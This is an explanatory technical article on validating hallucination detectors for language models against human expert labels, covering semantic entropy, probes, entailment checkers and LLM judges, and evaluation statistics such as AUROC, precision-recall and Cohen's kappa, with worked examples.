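# Validating Automated Hallucination Detectors Against Human Expert Annotation

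## Hallucination detectors, their scores and the expert labels they are checked against

A hallucination detector is a program that estimates whether a language model's output is false or unsupported by the text the model was meant to work from. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. This procedure does not check the output against the facts, so an invented citation can read as smoothly as a real one. Detectors run either while the model is writing or afterwards. Most return a detector score, a number that is higher when the output is more likely to be hallucinated. Software then turns the score into a flag, a yes-or-no warning that a user or reviewer sees.

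To test whether a detector's warnings are worth heeding, researchers collect model outputs, label each one "hallucinated" or "sound", and compare the labels with the detector's scores. The labels that a study treats as correct are its reference labels. Domain experts are well suited to supply them, since a physician can assess medical answers and a lawyer can look up cited cases. Because experts' time is expensive, many studies instead use proxy labels, which come from a program that measures word overlap with a stored answer or from a second language model that judges the output. A detector that agrees well with proxy labels may not agree well with experts.

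### What counts as a hallucination

Before labelling an output, an expert must know what it should agree with, and researchers have defined this differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers also compared outputs with the source, and counted a phrase as hallucinated if the document did not support it, even if it was true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, they also used the term for false statements about the world.

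The two usages can give opposite labels to the same sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies open questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every study should name its reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under that reference and rule. A claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown, which is more lenient than the summarisation tradition, where an unsupported addition counts as a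 hallucination.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats falsehood as a separate problem, which it calls factuality. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks it after the Paris Games where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it is consistent with the training data. If the user instead gives the model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games were in fact held in Paris.

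The label can also depend on the model's tone. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, the annotators counted a fabricated claim as a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact. They labeled a wrong answer with an admission of doubt as an ordinary error. The same detector would be checked against different labels under each of these rules, so its measured accuracy would change.

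A hallucination, in the broad sense, is model output that is false or that its source text does not support. The difference between the two matters for detectors, because a score that reflects the model's uncertainty about the world does not necessarily show whether a summary strays from its document. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores separately on output that the supplied context did not support and on failures of knowledge that a model should have from training. The scores' association with hallucination varied widely between the settings and was often weak. The study used small models from 2023 (Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) because human labels for context support existed only for the outputs of older models.

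Errors also differ in whether they repeat. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" only for output that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes the answer. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Given the same instructions each time, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data instead gives the same wrong answer every time.

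Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this second pattern in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's top-choice answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if the top-choice answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. In Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Those models date from 2024, so the trend may not carry over to current systems. If it does, a growing share of the errors in better models will be ones that repeated sampling cannot expose.

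### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' detector relies on confabulations being arbitrary. It asks the model the same question several times (ten in the main experiments), with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one. The test includes the question as context, because "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails and follows from "The capital of France is Paris." A separate model, GPT-3.5 in the published experiments, compares the answers.

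The last step measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

with the sum running over all groups. In the full version, p(c) comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group. Some commercial models do not disclose these, so Farquhar and colleagues also offer a discrete version, in which p(c) is simply the fraction of the sampled answers that fall into the group. They found that it works about as well.

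Suppose that six of ten answers to the Sotorasib question name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names some other protein. The discrete entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would range from 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning to a maximum of ln 10, about 2.30, if each had a different meaning.

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the sampled answers share one meaning, whether that meaning is right or wrong, so no threshold can separate ten identical wrong answers from ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help where a model is systematically wrong. When Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors alone, it distinguished wrong answers from right ones about as well as chance, and on some models worse.

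A correct answer can also receive a high score, because semantic entropy describes the question, not the particular answer the user receives. In the 6–3–1 case, the user will probably see the majority answer, KRAS G12C, which is correct but still has a score of 0.90. The grouping can also be too fine. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, which some samples answered with "1998" and others with "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program split the answers into two groups and registered uncertainty where a human reader would have seen hardly any.

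Longer texts need an extra stage because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used a program to split each text into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered each question three times. They calculated the entropy of each question's answers, including the original claim as one of them, and averaged it over a claim's questions to get the claim's score.

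### Linear probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that the sampling needed for semantic entropy adds five to ten times the computation of a single answer. A probe avoids this sampling by using the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that the network computes internally for each token. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum z to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z). For example, activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5 give a sum of 0.6 and a score of 0.65.

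A training algorithm adjusts the probe's weights on labeled examples until hallucinated examples tend to score high and sound ones low. The probe therefore depends on labels before it is validated, and any systematic error in those labels can end up in the weights.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) attached probes of this sort to open models such as Llama 3.3 70B, at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. The probe scores each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation. The labels are proxy labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which picked out names, dates, citations and similar entities and searched the web for evidence of each. An entity usually covers several tokens, and Obeso and colleagues gave it the highest of their scores, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the final digits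 may be wrong, and averaging over the phrase would dilute the signal.

Kossen and colleagues trained their probes to predict semantic entropy rather than truth. For each training question, they stored the activations from one answer, sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy of the ten. They then split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the cut-off that minimised the total squared distance between the values and their group's mean. The probe learns to predict these labels from the activations, so training requires no reference answers. Once trained, it needs only a single pass through the model, and a version that uses the activations at the last token of the question can produce a score before the model starts its answer. However, a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way enters the training set as "low", and nothing in the training would push its score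 up.

Both kinds of probe require access to a network's internals, so a customer with only text access to a closed model cannot run one on that model. However, Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one open model also works fairly well on text from another model.

### Checkers based on entailment or an LLM judge

A checker takes a text and a source and tests whether the source supports the text. It does not need access to the model that wrote the text.

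Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a checker built to run on a consumer graphics card. A small language model first copies the separate claims out of the response. The program cuts the source into at most 31 pieces at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteenths. An entailment model (a classifier with 435 million parameters, far smaller than a chatbot) then compares every claim with every piece and returns the probabilities that the piece entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, and the two may come from different pieces. A claim that the source doesn't address scores near zero.

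The program scores a whole response by subtracting the geometric mean of its claim scores from 1, and flags the response if the result is above 0.5. Three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a hallucination score of about 0.20. If the third claim had almost no support and scored 0.05 instead, the result would be 0.67, and the response would be flagged. If any claim scores zero or less, the program sets the score for the whole response to 1, so a single contradicted claim is enough to flag a response even if every other claim is correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose this rule for auditing, where a single false statement can invalidate a document.

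An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an output is correct or supported. Some designs produce a graded score, and others only a flag. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge splits the response into claims and assesses each one, and the hallucination score is the share of claims that are not supported. A response with nine supported claims and one false one scores 0.1, while the entailment checker would give it the maximum of 1 if the source clearly contradicted the false claim. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge summaries. Each had to give a reason and quote the shortest unsupported phrase it could find, or return "none", and a program labelled the summary "hallucinated" if the judge quoted a phrase.

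LLM judges also produce many of the proxy labels in the literature. A study that uses one judge as the detector and another as the reference measures agreement between two language models, which may make the same mistakes.

### Units and thresholds

If a ten-sentence discharge summary contains one wrong drug dose, an expert can label the whole answer as hallucinated, the claim about the dose as false, or only the entity, here the figure for the dose, as wrong. She can also mark the span, the exact stretch of characters that is wrong. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks for detectors are built, points out that claim or span labels can be combined into a label for the answer, but not the reverse, because an answer label doesn't show where the error is. Scores obtained on different units are not comparable, and even when annotators all mark spans, they often disagree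 about where a wrong span begins and ends.

The software flags every output whose score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. Some studies fix the threshold at 0.5, which suits a score meant as a probability, but semantic entropy has no such midpoint. *HACK* (2025) instead sorted model answers into certain and uncertain ones using the threshold that misclassified the fewest answers. Averaged over questions from two trivia and search datasets, between 9% and 43% of hallucinated answers had high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Obeso and colleagues applied the threshold during generation. When any token scored above it, the system stopped and replied that it did not know. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but a meaningful cut in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct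 answers.

Belikova and Rykov treat the threshold and the rule for combining claims as part of what a study measures. For the person who receives the flags, changing a probe's threshold makes it a different detector.

### A running example

The following numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Experts have labelled 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs as hallucinated and 900 as sound. A detector with a fixed threshold has flagged some of the 1,000 outputs.

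| | Hallucinated (expert label) | Sound (expert label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true flags | 135 false flags | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 misses | 765 correct passes | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four ratios summarize the table. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are hallucinated (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it does not flag (765 of 900, or 85%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated (80 of 215, or 37%). A reviewer who opens a flagged output will therefore find nothing wrong nearly two times out of three, even though sensitivity and specificity are both at least 80%. This happens because sound outputs are nine times as common as hallucinated ones, so wrongly flagging 15% of them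 produces 135 false flags, compared with 80 correct ones.

The same imbalance complicates the choice of threshold. The detector makes 155 mistakes, 20 misses and 135 false flags, while a program that never flagged anything would make only 100. If the threshold were chosen to minimize mistakes on these outputs, flagging nothing would therefore be better than using this detector. *HACK* faced this problem with real data, where hallucinations were relatively rare, and set its threshold on equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. With 100 of each, the detector in the example would make 35 mistakes and the program that flags nothing would make 100. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

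Validation has to treat three questions separately. The first is how well the score ranks outputs before any threshold is applied. The usual statistic for this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. The second is whether the flags match the experts' labels at the threshold in use. A detector can rank well and still flag far too many outputs, so *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the share of outputs flagged minus the prevalence alongside AUROC. In the running example, that difference is 21.5% minus 10%, or 11.5 percentage points of over-flagging. The third is whether the flags save the experts work. An expert who reads only the 215 flagged outputs skips 785, including 20 that are hallucinated. If the expert doesn't trust the flags and reads all 1,000 outputs, the detector saves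 no reading and adds 215 warnings to deal with.

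## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate change as the threshold moves.

### From thresholds to ordered pairs

Suppose a detector scores seven outputs. The three that experts labelled hallucinated score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four sound ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops past 0.9 and then 0.7, the detector flags two hallucinated outputs, and sensitivity rises from 0 to 2/3. When the threshold drops past 0.6, the detector flags a sound output for the first time, and the false-flag rate (the share of sound outputs flagged, or 1 minus specificity) rises from 0 to 1/4. Sensitivity reaches 1 when the threshold drops past 0.4, and lowering it further only adds false flags.

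The ROC curve plots the false-flag rate horizontally and sensitivity vertically. In this example it is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each hallucinated output moves it up by 1/3, and each sound output moves it right by 1/4. The staircase is 2/3 high over the first quarter of the width and 1 high over the rest, so the area under it is 1/6 + 3/4 = 11/12, or about 0.92.

Counting pairs gives the same number. The plot divides into 3 × 4 = 12 equal cells, one for each pairing of a hallucinated output with a sound one. A cell lies under the curve if the hallucinated output has the higher score, because the curve then climbs past that row before it crosses that column. Eleven of the 12 pairs are in the right order, and the exception is the hallucinated output at 0.4 and the sound one at 0.6. If the two scores in a pair were equal, the curve would cut the cell diagonally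 and leave half of it underneath. For m hallucinated and n sound outputs,

AUROC = (1/mn) Σ S(h, s)

where the sum runs over all pairs, and S is 1 if the hallucinated output's score h is higher than the sound output's score s, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower.

AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to compare imaging methods. It holds for any distribution of scores. Random scores give an area of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

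### Why the area is not a percentage of correct decisions

A detector's AUROC can be higher or lower than its accuracy, the share of outputs it classifies correctly. The detector above has an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies five of the seven outputs correctly (71%), and it gets at most six right (86%) at any threshold. In the running example, a program that never flags anything classifies 90% of the outputs correctly, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every output the same score, which makes every pair a tie.

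Hanley and McNeil compare AUROC to an experiment in which a reader sees one normal and one abnormal image and has to say which is which. Someone using a hallucination detector has a harder task, since they see one output at a time and do not know whether it contains a hallucination.

The pair-counting rule also works for an LLM judge that returns only flags, if a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0. At the running example's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.85, the judge flags only the hallucinated output in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of pairs. It flags both outputs in 12% and neither in 17%. These ties count half, so the area is 0.68 + 0.06 + 0.085 = 0.825. In general, the area for a single flag is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

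This puts judges that only output a flag at a disadvantage against detectors with graded scores. In Hanley and McNeil's data, a reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the AUROC was 0.893. Counting the top two grades as a flag and the other three as no flag gives a sensitivity of 44/51 and a specificity of 45/58, and the AUROC drops to 0.82. It drops because the flag discards the reader's distinctions within each group, even though the underlying ratings are the same.

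### The same AUROC at different prevalences

Because AUROC compares hallucinated outputs with sound ones, it does not depend on how many there are of each. If every sound output in the seven-output example appeared ten times, 110 of 120 pairs would be in the right order, and the area would still be 0.92. Precision does depend on the mix. With prevalence π,

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

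The table applies this to 1,000 outputs at the running example's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 85%.

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 75 | 84% |
| 10% | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| 2% | 16 | 147 | 10% |

The AUROC for this flag is 0.825 in every row. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give a similar example with 20 cases and sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 0.6. When the number of positive cases falls from ten to five, precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33.

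The ROC curve plots recall against the false-flag rate, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that most flags will be right, although Farquhar and colleagues describe AUROC as accounting for both precision and recall. The prevalence of errors in their tests was partly a design choice, because they withheld the passages that came with some of the questions after finding that models given the passages made too few errors to study. A product that supplies its model with documents may have a much lower prevalence, and the same sensitivity and specificity would then give lower precision.

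AUROC stays constant only if the kinds of hallucinated and sound outputs stay the same. If a newer model makes fewer but subtler errors, prevalence falls and the detector's ranking may also get worse.

### Thresholds, calibration and severity

Detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently. A flag with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 100% has an AUROC of 0.825, and so does one with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 65%. On the 1,000 outputs of the running example, the first would miss 35 hallucinations and raise no false alarms, while the second would miss none and raise 315 false alarms. Hanley and McNeil note that graded scores can have the same problem, because two ROC curves can cross and still have the same area under them.

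AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is whether a score can be read as a probability. If a detector is well calibrated, about 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are hallucinated. Dividing all the scores in the seven-output example by ten would not change their order, so the AUROC would stay the same. But a program with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing, and a user who read 0.09 as a 9% risk would be badly misled about the most suspicious output.

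AUROC gives every hallucinated output the same weight, whether it contains a wrong drug dose or a misspelled street name. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, calculated AUROC separately for errors of different sizes. They wrote answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, changed the correct number by increasing amounts, and ran the text through Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. One detector score, based on how much each token attends to itself, had an AUROC of 0.61 for the smallest errors in dates and 0.75 for the largest. These figures are probably slightly too high, since each is the best result from any of the model's 32 layers. A single AUROC for all the errors would depend on how many of each size the test included. The size of an error also differs from its harm, since a small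 change in a dose can matter more than a large one in a date.

A detector's AUROC also depends on the type of error. Yeats and colleagues also tested a "hidden score", which measures how widely the model's activations spread out over a response. On multiplication questions, it had an AUROC of 0.99 for answers that broke off early and 0.00 for incoherent answers, which repeated the response with conflicting numbers. An AUROC of 0 means that every incoherent answer scored lower than every correct one. Reversing the score would fix this, but would lower the AUROC for unfinished answers to 0.01.

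### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Combining outputs from several tasks adds pairs in which the hallucinated output comes from one task and the sound output from another. A detector can order these correctly just by recognizing which task is harder.

Suppose a model hallucinates in 20 of 100 answers about well-known people and in 80 of 100 about obscure ones. A detector scores every answer about an obscure person higher than any answer about a well-known one, but within each group its scores are random, with an AUROC of 0.5. Pooling the groups gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one hallucinated and one sound answer. In 6,400 pairs, the hallucinated answer is about an obscure person and the sound one is about a well-known person, so the order is right. In 400, the reverse is true, so the order is wrong. In the remaining 3,200, both answers come from the same group, and about half of these pairs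 are in the right order. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80, although the detector cannot tell a hallucinated answer from a sound one about the same kind of person. Its scores might help someone decide which topics to check, but not which answers within a topic.

Pooling different subjects can also lower the AUROC. For the largest errors, Yeats and colleagues' hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 for multiplication, 0.69 for dates and 0.53 for word counts, but only 0.57 when they combined the three. The typical score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. They then changed the number in each response by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction and measured how many standard deviations the original response's score lay from the average for the altered versions. On the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The method needs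 plausible alternatives to an answer, which are easy to make for numbers but harder for a sentence in a medical report.

Reporting AUROC separately for each task avoids the problem of pooling outputs across tasks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses AUROC as its main measure and averages it over datasets. An average can still hide large differences. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe named SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 on tool calls and 0.67 on summaries, both measured against proxy labels from GPT-4o-mini.

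### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity as the threshold falls. In the seven-output example, precision is 1 when the software flags the first and second hallucinated outputs, and 3/4 when it flags the third. The mean of these three values, called average precision, is a common estimate of the area under the curve. Here it is 0.92, which happens to equal the AUROC. If each sound output appeared ten times, precision at the third hallucinated output would fall to 3/13 and average precision to 0.74, while the AUROC would stay at 0.92.

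Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision-recall curve when one class is much rarer than the other, because precision directly measures the share of flags that are right. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, warns that AUROC neglects precision when classes are imbalanced, and advises treating the rare class as the positive one. Random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the prevalence, so an area of 0.40 is no better than chance on a dataset where 40% of outputs are hallucinated, but much better than chance where 2% are. Areas from datasets with different prevalences are therefore not directly comparable.

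McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better way to compare models whenever positives are rare. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen hallucinated output, FPR(t) the false-flag rate with the threshold at t, and F(t) the share of all outputs that score above t. They prove that

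AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

where E is the average over hallucinated outputs. Dividing by F(t) gives more weight to false flags at high thresholds, where the software flags few outputs. If a hallucinated output is ranked just below a sound one, swapping the two always improves AUROC by the same amount, but it improves AUPRC more near the top of the ranking than near the bottom.

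This makes AUPRC suitable when a reviewer will look at only a few of the highest-scoring outputs and false alarms do serious harm. When missed hallucinations are the greater danger, the threshold will be low, and AUPRC gives the least weight to the low-scoring outputs that matter most. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for this case and for comparisons where nobody yet knows how people will use the detector. However, AUROC does not favour low-scoring outputs either, so sensitivity at the planned threshold is a more direct measure of how well the detector avoids missing hallucinations.

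McDermott and colleagues also found that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups with a higher prevalence. In one simulation with two groups, choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the group with 5% prevalence and worsened it in the group with 1%, while choosing by AUROC improved both. The effect was less consistent in real data where the groups' prevalences were closer. For a hallucination detector, the groups could be subjects on which the language model makes many errors and subjects on which it makes few.

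### Parts of the ROC curve

If reviewers can tolerate only a few false alarms, most of the ROC curve is irrelevant to them. A partial area covers only the false-flag rates of interest. Up to a false-flag rate of 25%, the area in the seven-output example is 0.167 out of a possible 0.25, or 67%, noticeably lower than the full AUROC of 0.92. Random scores would get 12.5% on this scale, not 50%, so a partial area is hard to interpret unless its range and scaling are given.

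Sensitivity at a fixed false-flag rate is easier to explain. A hospital might accept flags on 5% of sound outputs and ask what share of hallucinated outputs the detector would then catch. The threshold should come from a separate set of labelled outputs, because choosing it on the test data tends to make the result look too good. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a review for radiologists, lists both measures among the concepts needed to use ROC analysis correctly. They are suitable when the limit on false alarms is known, whereas the full area is more useful for early comparisons between detectors.

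### The rejection-accuracy curve

A system can also use a detector to choose which answers to withhold. To evaluate this use, Farquhar and colleagues rank the answers by score, remove the most suspicious ones and calculate the accuracy of the rest. In the running example, withholding the 215 flagged outputs would raise accuracy from 90% to 97% (765 of 785), but 135 of the withheld answers would be sound. The rejection-accuracy curve plots this accuracy for every possible share of withheld answers, and the area under it is the AURAC.

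Farquhar and colleagues point out that AURAC is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's accuracy. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a detector with random scores has an expected AURAC of 0.90, because withholding answers at random does not change the expected accuracy of the rest. If a model is right half the time, even a perfect detector gets only about 0.85, because the system must withhold half the answers to remove all the errors. AURAC is therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same model and questions, but not across models.

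The curve can show more than the area under it. In Farquhar and colleagues' test on GPT-4 biographies, filtering by semantic entropy left the most accurate set of claims until the system had rejected about 20% of all claims. After that, asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true gave slightly more accurate results. The better method therefore depended on how many claims the system could withhold.

### Confidence intervals

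An AUROC from a sample of outputs would be somewhat different in another sample. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. For an area A from m hallucinated and n sound outputs,

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn}

Q₁ is the probability that two random hallucinated outputs both score higher than a random sound one, and Q₂ is the probability that a random hallucinated output scores higher than two random sound ones. When planning a study, researchers can approximate Q₁ by A/(2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A²/(1 + A), where A is the expected area under the curve. If A is 0.85 and there are 40 outputs of each kind, the standard error is 0.044, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 0.76 to 0.94. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many outputs.

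Prevalence affects the width of the confidence interval, though not the area itself. For an area of 0.85 and 1,000 labelled outputs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.012 at 50% prevalence, 0.025 at 10% and 0.054 at 2%. At 2%, only 20 outputs are hallucinated, and labelling many more sound outputs would barely reduce the standard error.

DeLong's method (1988) estimates the standard error from the scores themselves. For each hallucinated output, it calculates the share of sound outputs that score lower, and for each sound output, the share of hallucinated outputs that score higher, counting ties as half. It divides the variance of each set of shares by the number of outputs in the set, adds the results and takes the square root. The seven-output example has a standard error of 0.12, so the 95% interval would run from 0.69 to 1.15, even though an area cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil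 recommend an asymmetric interval when the area is close to 1 and the sample is small.

The method can also compare two detectors on the same outputs, allowing for the fact that both may do poorly on the same ones. If each detector had its own test set, it would need 652 hallucinated and 652 sound outputs, according to Hanley and McNeil's tables, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between areas of 0.70 and 0.75 (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). Testing both on the same outputs usually requires far fewer. Small differences reported without confidence intervals deserve little weight. Li and colleagues report their main results without intervals, and their average areas for Llama 3.2 3B were 0.661 for detectors that use only text, 0.665 for those that use token probabilities and 0.659 for those that use the model's internals.

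Farquhar and colleagues also leave out standard errors for their averages because they consider consistent results across datasets better evidence than the sampling error within each one. This argument is reasonable when a method leads by a wide margin on many datasets, but readers still need a confidence interval to know how precise the AUROC is on any one of them.

The bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling the test set. A program draws outputs at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the AUROC, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This interval cannot go above 1, and the same procedure works for average precision or AURAC. However, if the test set contains only a handful of hallucinations, the bootstrap keeps reusing them and may understate the uncertainty.

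In their basic form, all these methods assume that the outputs are independent, but claims from the same document usually are not. Farquhar and colleagues' biography test has 150 claims, 45 of them wrong, from only 21 biographies. If GPT-4 knows little about a person, several claims in that biography may be wrong and have high scores for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all the claims in a biography are right or wrong together and have the same score, the test has only 21 independent observations, and the interval should be about √(150/21), or 2.7, times as wide as one for 150 independent claims.

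The bootstrap can account for this if the program draws whole biographies with all their claims. Drawing claims separately would usually make the interval too narrow. Several answers to one question, or several summaries of one patient's record, should also be drawn together. To compare two detectors, the program should score each resampled set with both and record the difference in AUROC.

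## Agreement beyond chance between a detector and experts

A detector with a fixed threshold, like an expert, labels each output as either hallucinated or sound, so the simplest way to compare them is to count how often their labels match. In the running example, they match on 80 hallucinated outputs and 765 sound ones out of 1,000, an observed agreement of 0.845. But a program that never flags anything would reach 0.90. Statisticians therefore correct for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, though they differ on how.

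### Cohen's kappa

The most common correction is Cohen's kappa, as Shankar and Bangdiwala note in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. The detector flags 21.5% of the outputs, and the experts label 10% as hallucinated. If the flags had nothing to do with the labels, an output would have both a flag and a "hallucinated" label in 0.215 × 0.10 = 2.15% of cases, and neither in 0.785 × 0.90 = 70.65%. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.728. With Pₒ for observed and Pₑ for chance agreement,

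κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.845 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.43

The denominator is the largest possible gain over chance, so the detector achieves 43% of that gain. For the program that never flags anything, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 0.90, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Like AUROC, kappa should be reported with a confidence interval. For these 1,000 outputs, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.036 and a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.50.

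Kappa changes with prevalence even if the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 85%. In a sample with 50% prevalence, observed agreement is 0.825, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.65. With 2% prevalence, observed agreement is slightly higher, at 0.849, but chance agreement is 0.824 and kappa is only 0.14. For a better detector, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.41 between the same two prevalences.

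Kappas from samples with different prevalences are therefore not comparable. A test set with equal numbers of hallucinated and sound outputs can give a kappa several times higher than the same detector would get in use. The low kappa at 2% prevalence still reflects a real problem, because most of the detector's flags are wrong there.

A reader can recover the full table from kappa if the study also reports the prevalence and the share of outputs flagged. In the running example, these are 0.10 and 0.215. A kappa of 0.43 and a chance agreement of 0.728 give an observed agreement of 0.845, so the share of outputs correctly flagged is (0.845 + 0.10 + 0.215 − 1) / 2 = 0.08. The reader can then calculate sensitivity and specificity, and use them to calculate kappa at any other prevalence.

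### The kappa paradox and the alternatives

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two properties of kappa that they considered paradoxical. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate them with tables of 100 cases. In two of the tables the raters agree on 85 cases, but kappa is 0.70 where both say "yes" about half the time and 0.32 where one says "yes" to 85 cases and the other to 90. Kappa can also be higher when the raters differ more in how often they use a label. In two other tables the raters agree on 60 cases, and kappa is 0.13 where they say "yes" to 60 and 70 cases but 0.26 where they say "yes" to 60 and 30.

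Both effects come from the chance term. For two labels, it equals

Pₑ = ½ (1 + PI² − BI²)

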